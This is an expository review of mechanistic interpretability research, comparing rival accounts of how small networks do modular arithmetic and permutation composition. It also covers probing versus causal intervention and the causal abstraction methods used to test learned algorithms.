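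The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the networks in the paper followed this pattern. In many networks, including Transformers and simpler networks, with up to four layers, the first-layer neurons could also be replaced with fitted waves without losing accuracy. With modulus 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

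This is good evidence for the abstract algorithm, but it does not settle the dispute. The description covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how the network combines $a$ and $b$, the step where the two algorithms differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that the two architectures learn different algorithms in the first place. They looked at the inputs to all the MLP neurons that share a frequency. Each input is again a sum of two waves, approximately $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi')$, but the phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$ may differ. If the phases are equal, the input is

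$$\cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb).$$

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Every neuron at that frequency depends on these same two numbers, and plotting the numbers for all pairs $(a, b)$ fills a disc. If attention had already added the angles, as Zhong and colleagues proposed for the Clock, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point and the plot would be a circle.

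Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined Zhong and colleagues' released Clock and Pizza networks and found a disc in both, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. They also trained 703 networks of each kind and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. Neurons with equal phases peak where $a = b$, and most neurons in both kinds of network peaked at or near there. For comparison, they trained simpler networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, and the peaks in those were widely scattered. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the fixed-attention and ordinary-attention networks were at least five times closer to each other than to the comparison networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, does not occur naturally in practice.

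Some differences between the two kinds of network remain, however. Neither of the two measurements always separated them when recalculated on all possible inputs, but gradient symmetricity still differed strongly on average. In networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons also received a term that already depended on $a+b$, so attention was doing a small part of the multiplication.

The disc is also evidence only against a Clock in which attention does all the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues traced the products at three of the modulo-113 network's five frequencies mainly to the MLP, and their account requires only that $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ appear by the end of that layer. The best place to distinguish the rivals is therefore the MLP's input, where a circle would mean that attention adds the angles and a disc would mean that it mostly averages the points. The discs suggest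 that the two architectures learn variants of one algorithm and differ mainly in how much attention contributes to the multiplication. Researchers could test whether that contribution matters by removing the product terms from the MLP's input and measuring how much the loss rises.

Algorithms sometimes look different only because of the choice of coordinates. Researchers had found waves at all frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained such a network with modulus 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 MLP neurons had a single dominant frequency. Nguyen then relabelled each number by the power of 3 that produces it modulo 113, so 9 became 2 and 27 became 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their labels, as in $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$. In the new order, 496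 neurons had a single dominant frequency, and the embedding had only four key frequencies. The network was therefore multiplying numbers by adding their labels.

### Composing permutations

The other dispute concerns permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called $S_5$. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and has to find $ab$, the single permutation with the same effect as doing $b$ and then $a$. The order matters, unlike in addition.

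For example, with three items, let $a$ swap the items in places 1 and 2, and let $b$ swap those in places 2 and 3. The product $ab$ applies $b$ first and then $a$. It sends item 1 to place 2, item 2 to place 3, and item 3 through place 2 to place 1.

A matrix can express the same thing. Put a 1 in row $p$ and column $i$ if the permutation sends item $i$ to place $p$, and put zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the matrices then composes the permutations:

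$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A representation, written $\rho$, is any rule that assigns matrices to the elements of a group in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and for a permutation matrix it counts the items that stay put. To compare $ab$ with a possible answer $c$, one can compute

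$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. This counts the items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. In the example, the correct answer scores 3 and every other permutation scores 0 or 1.

In the matrix algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues, the embeddings store the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the ReLU neurons multiply them, and the output weights compute the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$ for every $c$. If the matrices are two-dimensional rotations, this trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the logit in the Clock algorithm.

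Chughtai and colleagues' main network for $S_5$ had one layer of 128 neurons and no attention, and it used two representations. The "sign" representation is a single number, 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The "standard" representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices, which come from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices after removing the direction that no permutation changes. The logits had a correlation of 0.509 with the traces of the sign representation, 0.767 with those of the standard representation, and zero with those of all the others. Together, the two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. The matrices for $ab$ could also be recovered almost exactly from the neurons.

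They backed this up with ablations:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Remove the standard representation of $ab$ from the neurons | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign representation of $ab$ from the neurons | 0.0009 |
| Replace the neurons with entries of the predicted matrices | $7.00 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.79. Removing the parts of the neurons that depend on $a$ alone or $b$ alone made no difference, although these parts made up over three quarters of the variance in the standard neurons. The evidence closely resembles that for the modulo-113 network, and neither explains how ReLU neurons multiply.

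### Matrices or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the two inputs to a neuron, one from $a$ and one from $b$, each took only a few distinct values, depending on which coset the permutation belonged to. A coset is built from a subgroup, which is a set of permutations where composing any two gives another member of the set. For example, the permutations in $S_5$ that leave item 1 in place form a subgroup. Composing each of them with the same extra permutation gives a coset, such as all the permutations that send item 1 to place 5.

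One neuron can help check whether $ab$ belongs to that coset. Since $b$ is applied first, $ab$ sends item 1 to place 5 only if the place where $b$ puts item 1 is the same as the place from which $a$ fills place 5. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the network represents the five places by the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron subtracts the value of $b$'s place from the value of $a$'s place. If the result is zero, $ab$ is in the coset. If it is positive, the neuron fires and the output weights favour permutations outside the coset. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative results. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

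Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits this algorithm just as well. The trace counts the items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that contain both permutations, so a network that checks cosets will produce logits that correlate with traces. Weights that are constant on cosets will also be concentrated on certain representations, and ablating them will damage the network whether or not it multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

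Recovering $\rho(ab)$ does not distinguish between the accounts either. The entry in row 5 and column 1 of the permutation matrix for $ab$ is 1 exactly when $ab$ sends item 1 to place 5, so the 25 coset checks give the 25 entries of the matrix. A network can contain this matrix without having computed it by matrix multiplication, so finding the matrix cannot show how the network computed it.

Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing the network in ways that should have predictable effects. Reversing the sign of one input to the neurons destroyed accuracy, while reversing both left it intact, as expected if all that matters is whether the inputs sum to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$, which they said would not be predicted if the network were multiplying matrices.

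Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so the networks cannot use the coset algorithm. Every test still moved performance in the same direction as before. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.69%, and using the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045. Passing these tests therefore provides little support for the coset account, though failing them could have counted against it.

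### What both accounts left out

Wu and colleagues accepted both teams' observations about individual neurons but found both accounts incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step unexplained. Stander and colleagues didn't specify which values the neurons should give to the cosets, and many choices that satisfy their description would make the network perform badly. They also said little about the output weights and nothing about the often large constant that the network adds to each logit.

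The missing structure is in how the neurons fit together. The standard representation of $S_5$ has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each item, and a permutation moves the vectors the same way it moves the items. With four items, the vectors would point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues call such a set a $\rho$-set. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, and together the neurons cover all 25 pairs. The neurons also share one further vector, whose dot products with the five vectors give a single list of values $v(1), \dots, v(5)$ for the whole circuit.

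In terms of items and places, each possible answer $c$ then receives the penalty

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big[v(a^{-1}(c(i))) - v(b(i))\big].$$

Here $b(i)$ is the place where $b$ puts item $i$, and $a^{-1}(c(i))$ is the place from which $a$ moves an item to $c(i)$, the place where $c$ puts item $i$. For the correct answer, these two places are the same for every $i$, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, at least one difference is not zero, provided that the values in the list are all different. The differences add up to zero because each term takes every value in the list once, so at least one difference is positive and the wrong answer is penalised.

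This argument works only if all the neurons use the same list, which is why it is not enough to know that each neuron responds to cosets. With the three-item example from above and the values 2, 0 and −2, the scores are:

| Places of items 1, 2, 3 under $c$ | 1 2 3 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 | 3 2 1 | 3 1 2 | 2 3 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Penalty | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

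Both methods choose 2 3 1, but they score wrong answers differently. The permutation 3 2 1 has the same trace as 2 1 3 but twice the penalty. The logits of wrong answers could therefore help distinguish the two accounts, although a network that combines several circuits might blur the difference. In the network of Chughtai and colleagues, the traces left about 15% of the logit variance unexplained, and that remainder could include such a pattern.

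The new account also explains a puzzling finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest $\rho$-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

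Much of this dispute was therefore about incomplete descriptions of the same neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that weights that are constant on cosets and built from a single representation must have the form their account gives for a single neuron. The substantive disagreement about the algorithm was whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices, which can be resolved by examining the weights. If each neuron compares two values from a shared list, the network finds the answer without a separate matrix multiplication.

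Wu and colleagues found this structure in only 55 of the 100 networks they trained on $S_5$. In the others, the list of values varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. They discovered many of these exceptions when their attempts to prove the networks accurate failed. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams had reported, so neither property was enough to show which networks used the proposed algorithm.

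## Does the network use the quantities that can be read from it?

A network can contain a quantity that it never uses. In the modulo-113 network, researchers could tell from the output weights which directions in the neurons mattered, but they can rarely read an algorithm off the weights of deeper networks. Instead, they usually start from a candidate algorithm, list the intermediate quantities it would compute, and look for them in the activations.

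Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, tested this with a six-layer Transformer that solves sums of the form $a-(b-c)$, such as 617 − (555 − 602). The network receives each number as separate digits, so it has to assemble the values itself. In each layer, they found the ten directions along which the activations vary most and checked whether any of them tracked $a$, $b$ or $c$. One direction in layer 3 had a correlation of 0.973 with $b$. Scaling the activations along it changed the answer from 664 to values between about 200 and 1,000. They then calculated the value of $b$ that would give each new answer. The relationship between these values and the activations closely matched the one seen when $b$ itself changes (a correlation of 0.986).

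Another direction, in layer 4, would also have looked promising on correlation alone, with a correlation of 0.81 with $b$. But the same procedure approximated the real activations far less accurately than a constant guess would have, and Matsumoto and colleagues concluded that the network makes less use of this direction.

### Four criteria

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) proposes general criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method, developed on a simple task. The network sees pairs of numbers related by $y = wx$, followed by a new $x$, and has to predict its $y$. The value of $w$ differs between series and never appears in the input. An obvious method is to infer $w$ from the pairs and multiply it by the new $x$, which makes $w$ the intermediate quantity. But after one pair, the network could compute either $(y_1/x_1)\,x_2$ or $(x_2/x_1)\,y_1$,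 and the second gives the right answer without computing $w$.

For a method with its own distinctive intermediate quantity, the criteria are:

1. If the network uses the method, its activations encode the quantity.
2. If the network uses the method, it performs better when it encodes the quantity better.
3. If and only if the network uses the method, the quantity explains almost all the variance in some hidden state, meaning the activations at one point in the network.
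4. If and only if the network uses the method, a researcher can change the quantity in the activations and the output will change as the method predicts.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. They test the first with probes that predict $w$ from the activations. For the third, they reverse the probe and predict the activations from $w$ and $w^2$. This measures how much of the activations $w$ accounts for, which an ordinary probe doesn't show because it can succeed even when $w$ is only faintly represented.

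Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 networks with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 dimensions. The larger networks mostly encoded $w$ itself, a few networks encoded its square, and many of the smallest encoded neither. They then tried to make every network behave as if $w$ were 0.5. This fully succeeded in 4 networks, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. Some of the partial successes were networks that encoded $w^2$, which behaved sometimes as if $w$ were 0.5 and sometimes as if it were −0.5, which has the same square.

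### Three ways to predict a spring

They then applied the criteria to a mass on a frictionless spring, whose position $x$ and velocity $v$ obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\v\end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix}x\\v\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-\omega^2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network sees the position and velocity at regular intervals $\Delta t$ and has to predict the next pair. Both $\omega$, which sets how fast the spring oscillates, and $\Delta t$ vary between series. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three standard numerical methods. A linear multistep method combines several past states with their rates of change, using the matrix $A\Delta t$. A Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds smaller and smaller corrections, using powers of that matrix. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by a single matrix that gives the exact next state:

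$$e^{A\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac1\omega\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix exponential came out ahead on every criterion:

| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the quantity (best $R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
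| Variance of a hidden state explained (best) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that pass the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The test in the last row replaced a hidden state with the one the reverse probe predicted from the intermediate quantity. A network passed if it still did better than guessing the average.

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the networks probably use the matrix exponential. They attributed the moderate scores of the other two methods to the close relationship among the three quantities, since the matrix $e^{A\Delta t}$ is the sum of all the terms $(A\Delta t)^j/j!$. When they built artificial hidden states from $e^{A\Delta t}$ alone, the other two methods scored about as well on the first and third criteria as they had in the real networks. A quantity can therefore be readable from activations, and explain around half their variance, even when the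 activations were not built from it.

The results were much weaker for springs with friction. No method's quantity explained more than 16% of the variance in a hidden state, and all three together explained less than a quarter. One of the explanations that Kantamneni and colleagues offer is that the networks use a method outside their list. Such methods exist. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses the fact that one can predict a linear oscillator exactly from a few of its past values. Without friction, the rule is

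$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1},$$

and the velocity follows the same rule. This method needs only $\cos\omega\Delta t$, which is also an entry of $e^{A\Delta t}$. A network that stored only this number could do well on the third and fourth criteria for the matrix exponential while using a different method. The encoding score of 0.84 suggests that the frictionless networks store more of the matrix than that, but it doesn't show that they use the rest.

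### Does "if and only if" hold?

The last two criteria each assume that a network passes the test if and only if it uses the method. The rule for predicting a spring's motion from its past positions suggests that a network could pass without using the method. Studies of other networks suggest that a network could also use the method and fail.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, searched the language model Llama-2-7B for directions that encode a person's year of birth. The best direction they found with a probe had a variance of 3.83, while the model's most variable direction at the same point had a variance of 25,570. A model that does many things should not be expected to devote most of a hidden state to one quantity, so the third criterion is reasonable only for networks with a single narrow task. Even for those networks, the result depends on training. Kutluozen,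 Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained small networks whose final layer had to read two numbers from their features. The two numbers explained 99% of the variance in the features when training included weight decay and 78% when it did not, although both kinds of network recovered the numbers perfectly.

Emneby and colleagues' main result concerns the fourth criterion. They took prompts about two people and replaced the activation along a chosen direction in one prompt with its value from the other. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as without any intervention. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the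 probe, found a direction that reduced the error to 7.1. Training a direction specifically to make interventions succeed reduced it to 6.4. The ordinary probe had therefore missed a usable direction.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For each of the uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

$$\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

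where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, zero for an ordinary probe. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.0001. An ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 100, so the second direction dominates. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.01.

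The same thing happened in a small Transformer. Emneby and colleagues could use every possible input of up to eight tokens, so chance patterns in a sample could not have caused it. A single direction with almost no variance received over 91% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Too strong a penalty also made interventions worse in Llama, and Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty's strength by how well interventions work.

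A failed intervention can therefore mean that the researcher changed the wrong direction. Another pathway may also compensate for the change, so the 16 failures in the regression task are weak evidence that those networks ignore $w$. Reverse probes avoid the problem of finding the wrong direction because they never divide by a small variance in the activations. But the spring experiments replaced an entire hidden state with the reverse probe's prediction, which also erased anything else the state carried.

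Even the first criterion can lead researchers to the wrong part of the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a Transformer that counts the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the activations at an object's position, yet patching those activations between images could change the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes at the same positions were over 90% accurate, but patching had no effect.

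### Finding a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, separated reading from use on a task with an explicit candidate algorithm. Their Transformers receive a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a position $D$, and have to output the digit of $N$ at that position when written in base $B$. Positions count from the right, starting at zero. The answer is

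$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. To find digit 1 of 500 in base 12, divide 500 by $12^1$ to get 41.67, round down to 41, and take the remainder after division by 12, which is 5.

Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base absent from their training data. Darade and Thorat then probed the networks for each step of the formula. They also used linear regression to predict each quantity directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$, to see how accurately it could be predicted without the network.

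| Quantity | Best probe ($R^2$) | Where | Regression on $N$, $B$, $D$ ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 1.00 | $D$ token, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | 0.96 | $D$ token, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | 0.96 | $D$ token, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | Output, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in the order in which the formula uses them, which suggests that the network computes the power and the quotient at the $D$ token and then sends the result to the output. However, many of the intermediate quantities could also be read from untrained networks with the same architecture, in some cases almost as well. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score for $B^D$ in layer 0, but at most 33% for the two quotients at the $D$ token.

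Darade and Thorat next tested what the output positions take from the $D$ token. They first blocked only the output positions' attention to that token. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. The output therefore depends mostly on information taken from the token in early layers. The experiment doesn't identify that information, because the quotients can also be read early.

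To test whether the output reads the quotient from the $D$ token, they patched the route between them. They ran the network on a source prompt but had the output positions read the $D$ token's state from a donor prompt. They left the $D$ token's own residual stream and all other connections unchanged. Suppose the source asks for digit 1 of 500 in base 12 and the donor asks for digit 1 of 300 in base 12. If the output reads the quotient from the $D$ token, it will receive 25 instead of 41.67, and the answer should move from 5 towards 1. If it reads only $D$, nothing should change, because $D$ is the same in both prompts.

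With the route patched in every layer, the results were:

| Donor differs only in | Answers matching the source | Answers matching the donor |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

This refutes the proposal that the network computes the quotient at the $D$ token and passes it to the output. It also rules out $B^D$ as the value passed, since $B^D$ depends on $B$. The output positions use this route to get information about which digit is requested.

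Whether the network ever does the division is unknown. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine what they receive, so these positions could compute some version of the formula. A search for a smaller circuit suggested that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output by mostly separate routes. The circuits it found kept about 20% of the possible attention connections and still got 93.4% of answers right, but other circuits might do equally well. The patching experiment counted only complete answers, so it would have missed any effect on the logits too small to change a digit.

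The quotients may be readable at the $D$ token because a Transformer applies the same weights at every position, as Darade and Thorat point out. A transformation that helps at the output may produce related quantities elsewhere as a side effect.

### Comparing patterns of evidence

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, compared whole algorithms instead of testing one quantity at a time. They trained language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to follow sequences of up to 100 permutations of three or five items and report the order of the items after each one. For each of four candidate algorithms, they predicted what probing and patching would find if a model used it, and they call these predictions the algorithm's signature.

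The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer. The parallel algorithm finds the result in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four, so the length it covers doubles with each layer. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, then uses the associative method to find the correct order among those left.

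In their patching experiment, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence. They then restored the original activations in one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position, and measured how much this brought back the original answer. For eight permutations, numbered 0 to 7, the associative algorithm has the product of permutations 0 and 1 at position 1 after the first layer, the product of 0 to 3 at position 3 after the second, and the full product at position 7 after the third. Under this algorithm, bringing back the effect of the original first permutation requires restoring activations up to position 1 after the first layer, position 3 after the second, and position 7 after the third.

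| Algorithm | Sequence length at which a probe can read the result | Stretch to restore in patching |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one per layer | Grows by one per layer |
| Parallel | Full length after a fixed number of layers | Full length after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Doubles, but parity is readable early at full length | Doubles if both sequences have the same parity; otherwise full length once the network has computed parity |

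Some models matched the associative signature and others matched the parity-associative one. For every model, the probing and patching results matched the same signature. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms, although a parallel solution is possible in theory for three items.

Other measurements supported the division. In the models with the parity-associative signature, some early attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations, which helps determine whether the number of odd permutations is odd. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the other group. As sequences got longer, the parity-associative models still got the parity right after they began to get the order wrong, while the associative models began to get both wrong at the same length. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in later experiments. One model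 trained from scratch became unreliable on the exact state at position 9 but on parity only at position 91, while a model that started from pretrained weights became unreliable on both at position 8.

Li and colleagues describe the signatures as necessary but not sufficient. A model without the sequential pattern is not running the sequential algorithm as they describe it. However, an algorithm that nobody has thought of could produce the associative pattern. The signatures also do not show how a layer combines two permutations, which Chughtai, Stander and Wu and their colleagues disagreed about.

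### Controls for probes

Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can find before the network has learned anything. It can find a lot, because random weights still mix the inputs in many non-linear ways. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that a weighted sum of enough such mixtures can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, a probe was nearly perfect once it had about 100 random features.

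Probes can also succeed on larger networks that have not been trained. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on untrained language models scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three kinds of number comparison. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that probe scores for an untrained network that processes molecules were within 0.036 of those for the trained network on every chemical property tested. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so the paper concludes that its probes did not detect what training had achieved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating the random network as a formal null hypothesis. It also suggests finer comparisons, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained network.

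A regression on the raw input, in the form the network receives, tests whether a probe could compute the quantity without the network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained Transformers to halve even numbers and turn odd numbers $n$ into $3n+1$, with numbers written in base 8. Probes recovered $n$ modulo 16 perfectly from the trained network, the untrained network and the raw digits, because the last two digits determine it. The leading digit of the result was a more useful comparison. Probes predicted it with 61% accuracy from the raw digits, 85% from the untrained network and 99.5% from the trained network. Darade and Thorat's regression used $N$, $B$ and $D$ as three whole numbers, which is a weaker check than using a separate input for every possible digit.

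Neither control shows what a network uses. Training made $B^D$ far more readable at the $D$ token, but the network did not use the value at that token to produce its output. The value of $D$ is readable there even in an untrained network, because the token contains it, and the trained network's answers do depend on it. Patching a single route can distinguish these cases if each donor differs from the source in only one quantity. *Inside the Loop* (2026), which studies Transformers that repeatedly look up the next item in a permutation, uses an untrained model as a control for its probes and patches from a donor with the same starting item but a different permutation. The donor also needs a different correct answer, as Darade and Thorat required, or a successful transfer would look the same as no effect.

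## How is a whole algorithm tested by intervention?

Darade and Thorat's patching experiments tested one claim at a time, such as whether the output depends on the quotient stored at a particular token. An account of a whole algorithm consists of many claims, and researchers test them together in two main ways. In causal abstraction, they change a variable in both the network and the proposed algorithm and check whether the two still give the same output. In causal scrubbing, they make every replacement of activations that should be harmless if the account is right, and measure how well the network still performs.

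### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the first method using a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Their proposed algorithm computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. They write it as a causal model, in which a researcher can set one variable to any value, overriding its rule, while the other rules run as usual.

An alignment map assigns $S$ to a location $L_1$ in the network, and $w$, a copy of $z$, to a location $L_2$. To test $L_1$, the researcher picks two inputs, for example the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). The interchange intervention then goes as follows.

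1. Run the algorithm on the source, which gives $S = 9$.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set $S$ to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations at $L_1$.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace its activations at $L_1$ with the recorded ones.

If the account is right, the network must also output 12. Neither input gives 12 by itself, since the base adds up to 6 and the source to 15. Other possible roles for $L_1$ would lead to other outputs:

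| What $L_1$ contributes to the answer | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $y$ alone | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| $x + y$ | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

This pair of inputs cannot distinguish $x$ alone from $y$ alone, so the researcher has to repeat the test with many pairs. The full condition is that

$$N_{L_1 \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$$

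for every base $b$ and source $s$. Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and the subscript means that the named part takes its value from the run on $s$. There are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs. If the condition holds for all of them, and the matching condition holds for $w$ at $L_2$, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the detail but correctly predicts the effect of every such swap. $L_1$ may still contain traces of $z$ that a probe could read, but the test shows that they do not affect the answer.

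In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues ran the complete test on the task with two pairs of shapes. They set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the two-verdict algorithm. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Changing both verdicts at once takes a base input and two source inputs, so there are $81^3$, or 531,441, such interventions. The network matched the algorithm on all of them.

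### Degrees of faithfulness

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a special case of a general measure of how faithful an account is. To define such a measure, a researcher chooses which interventions to sample, how to compare the network's result with the algorithm's, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number.

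These choices affect the result. If the adding network outputs 13 instead of 12, interchange intervention accuracy counts a complete failure, while an average of the differences counts an error of 1. Under a worst-case measure, one large error in a million interventions would be enough to reject the account. The result also depends on which inputs are sampled. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Many other swaps also leave the algorithm's output unchanged, and a network can pass those even if the account is wrong. A score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary alignment map would score.

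Geiger and colleagues first used the method on networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways, and a tree-shaped logical algorithm determined the right answers. BERT, an early Transformer language model, reached 88% accuracy after further training, while an older type of network reached 46%. The interventions showed that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm but revealed no such structure in the other network.

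### Variables that no single neuron holds

The alignments so far assign each variable its own neurons. But a network may store two variables in the same neurons, along different directions. Suppose the adding network keeps $S$ and $w$ in two neurons as

$$n_1 = 0.6S - 0.8w, \qquad n_2 = 0.8S + 0.6w.$$

With the same base and source as before, $S$ should change from 3 to 9 while $w$ stays at 3. Swapping either neuron changes both variables:

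| Swap | $n_1$ and $n_2$ | $S$ and $w$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 and 4.2 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| First neuron | 0.6 and 4.2 | 3.72 and 2.04 | 5.76 |
| Second neuron | −0.6 and 10.8 | 8.28 and 6.96 | 15.24 |
| Direction of $S$ | 3 and 9 | 9 and 3 | 12 |

A researcher who tested only neurons would wrongly reject the account. Distributed Alignment Search, which Geiger and colleagues include in their framework, looks for the right directions by learning a rotation matrix $R$. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activation vectors for the base and source, the swap produces

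$$h' = R^{\top}\big(M R h_s + (I - M) R h_b\big),$$

where $M$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. In words, the method rotates both vectors, takes some coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts $R$ so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

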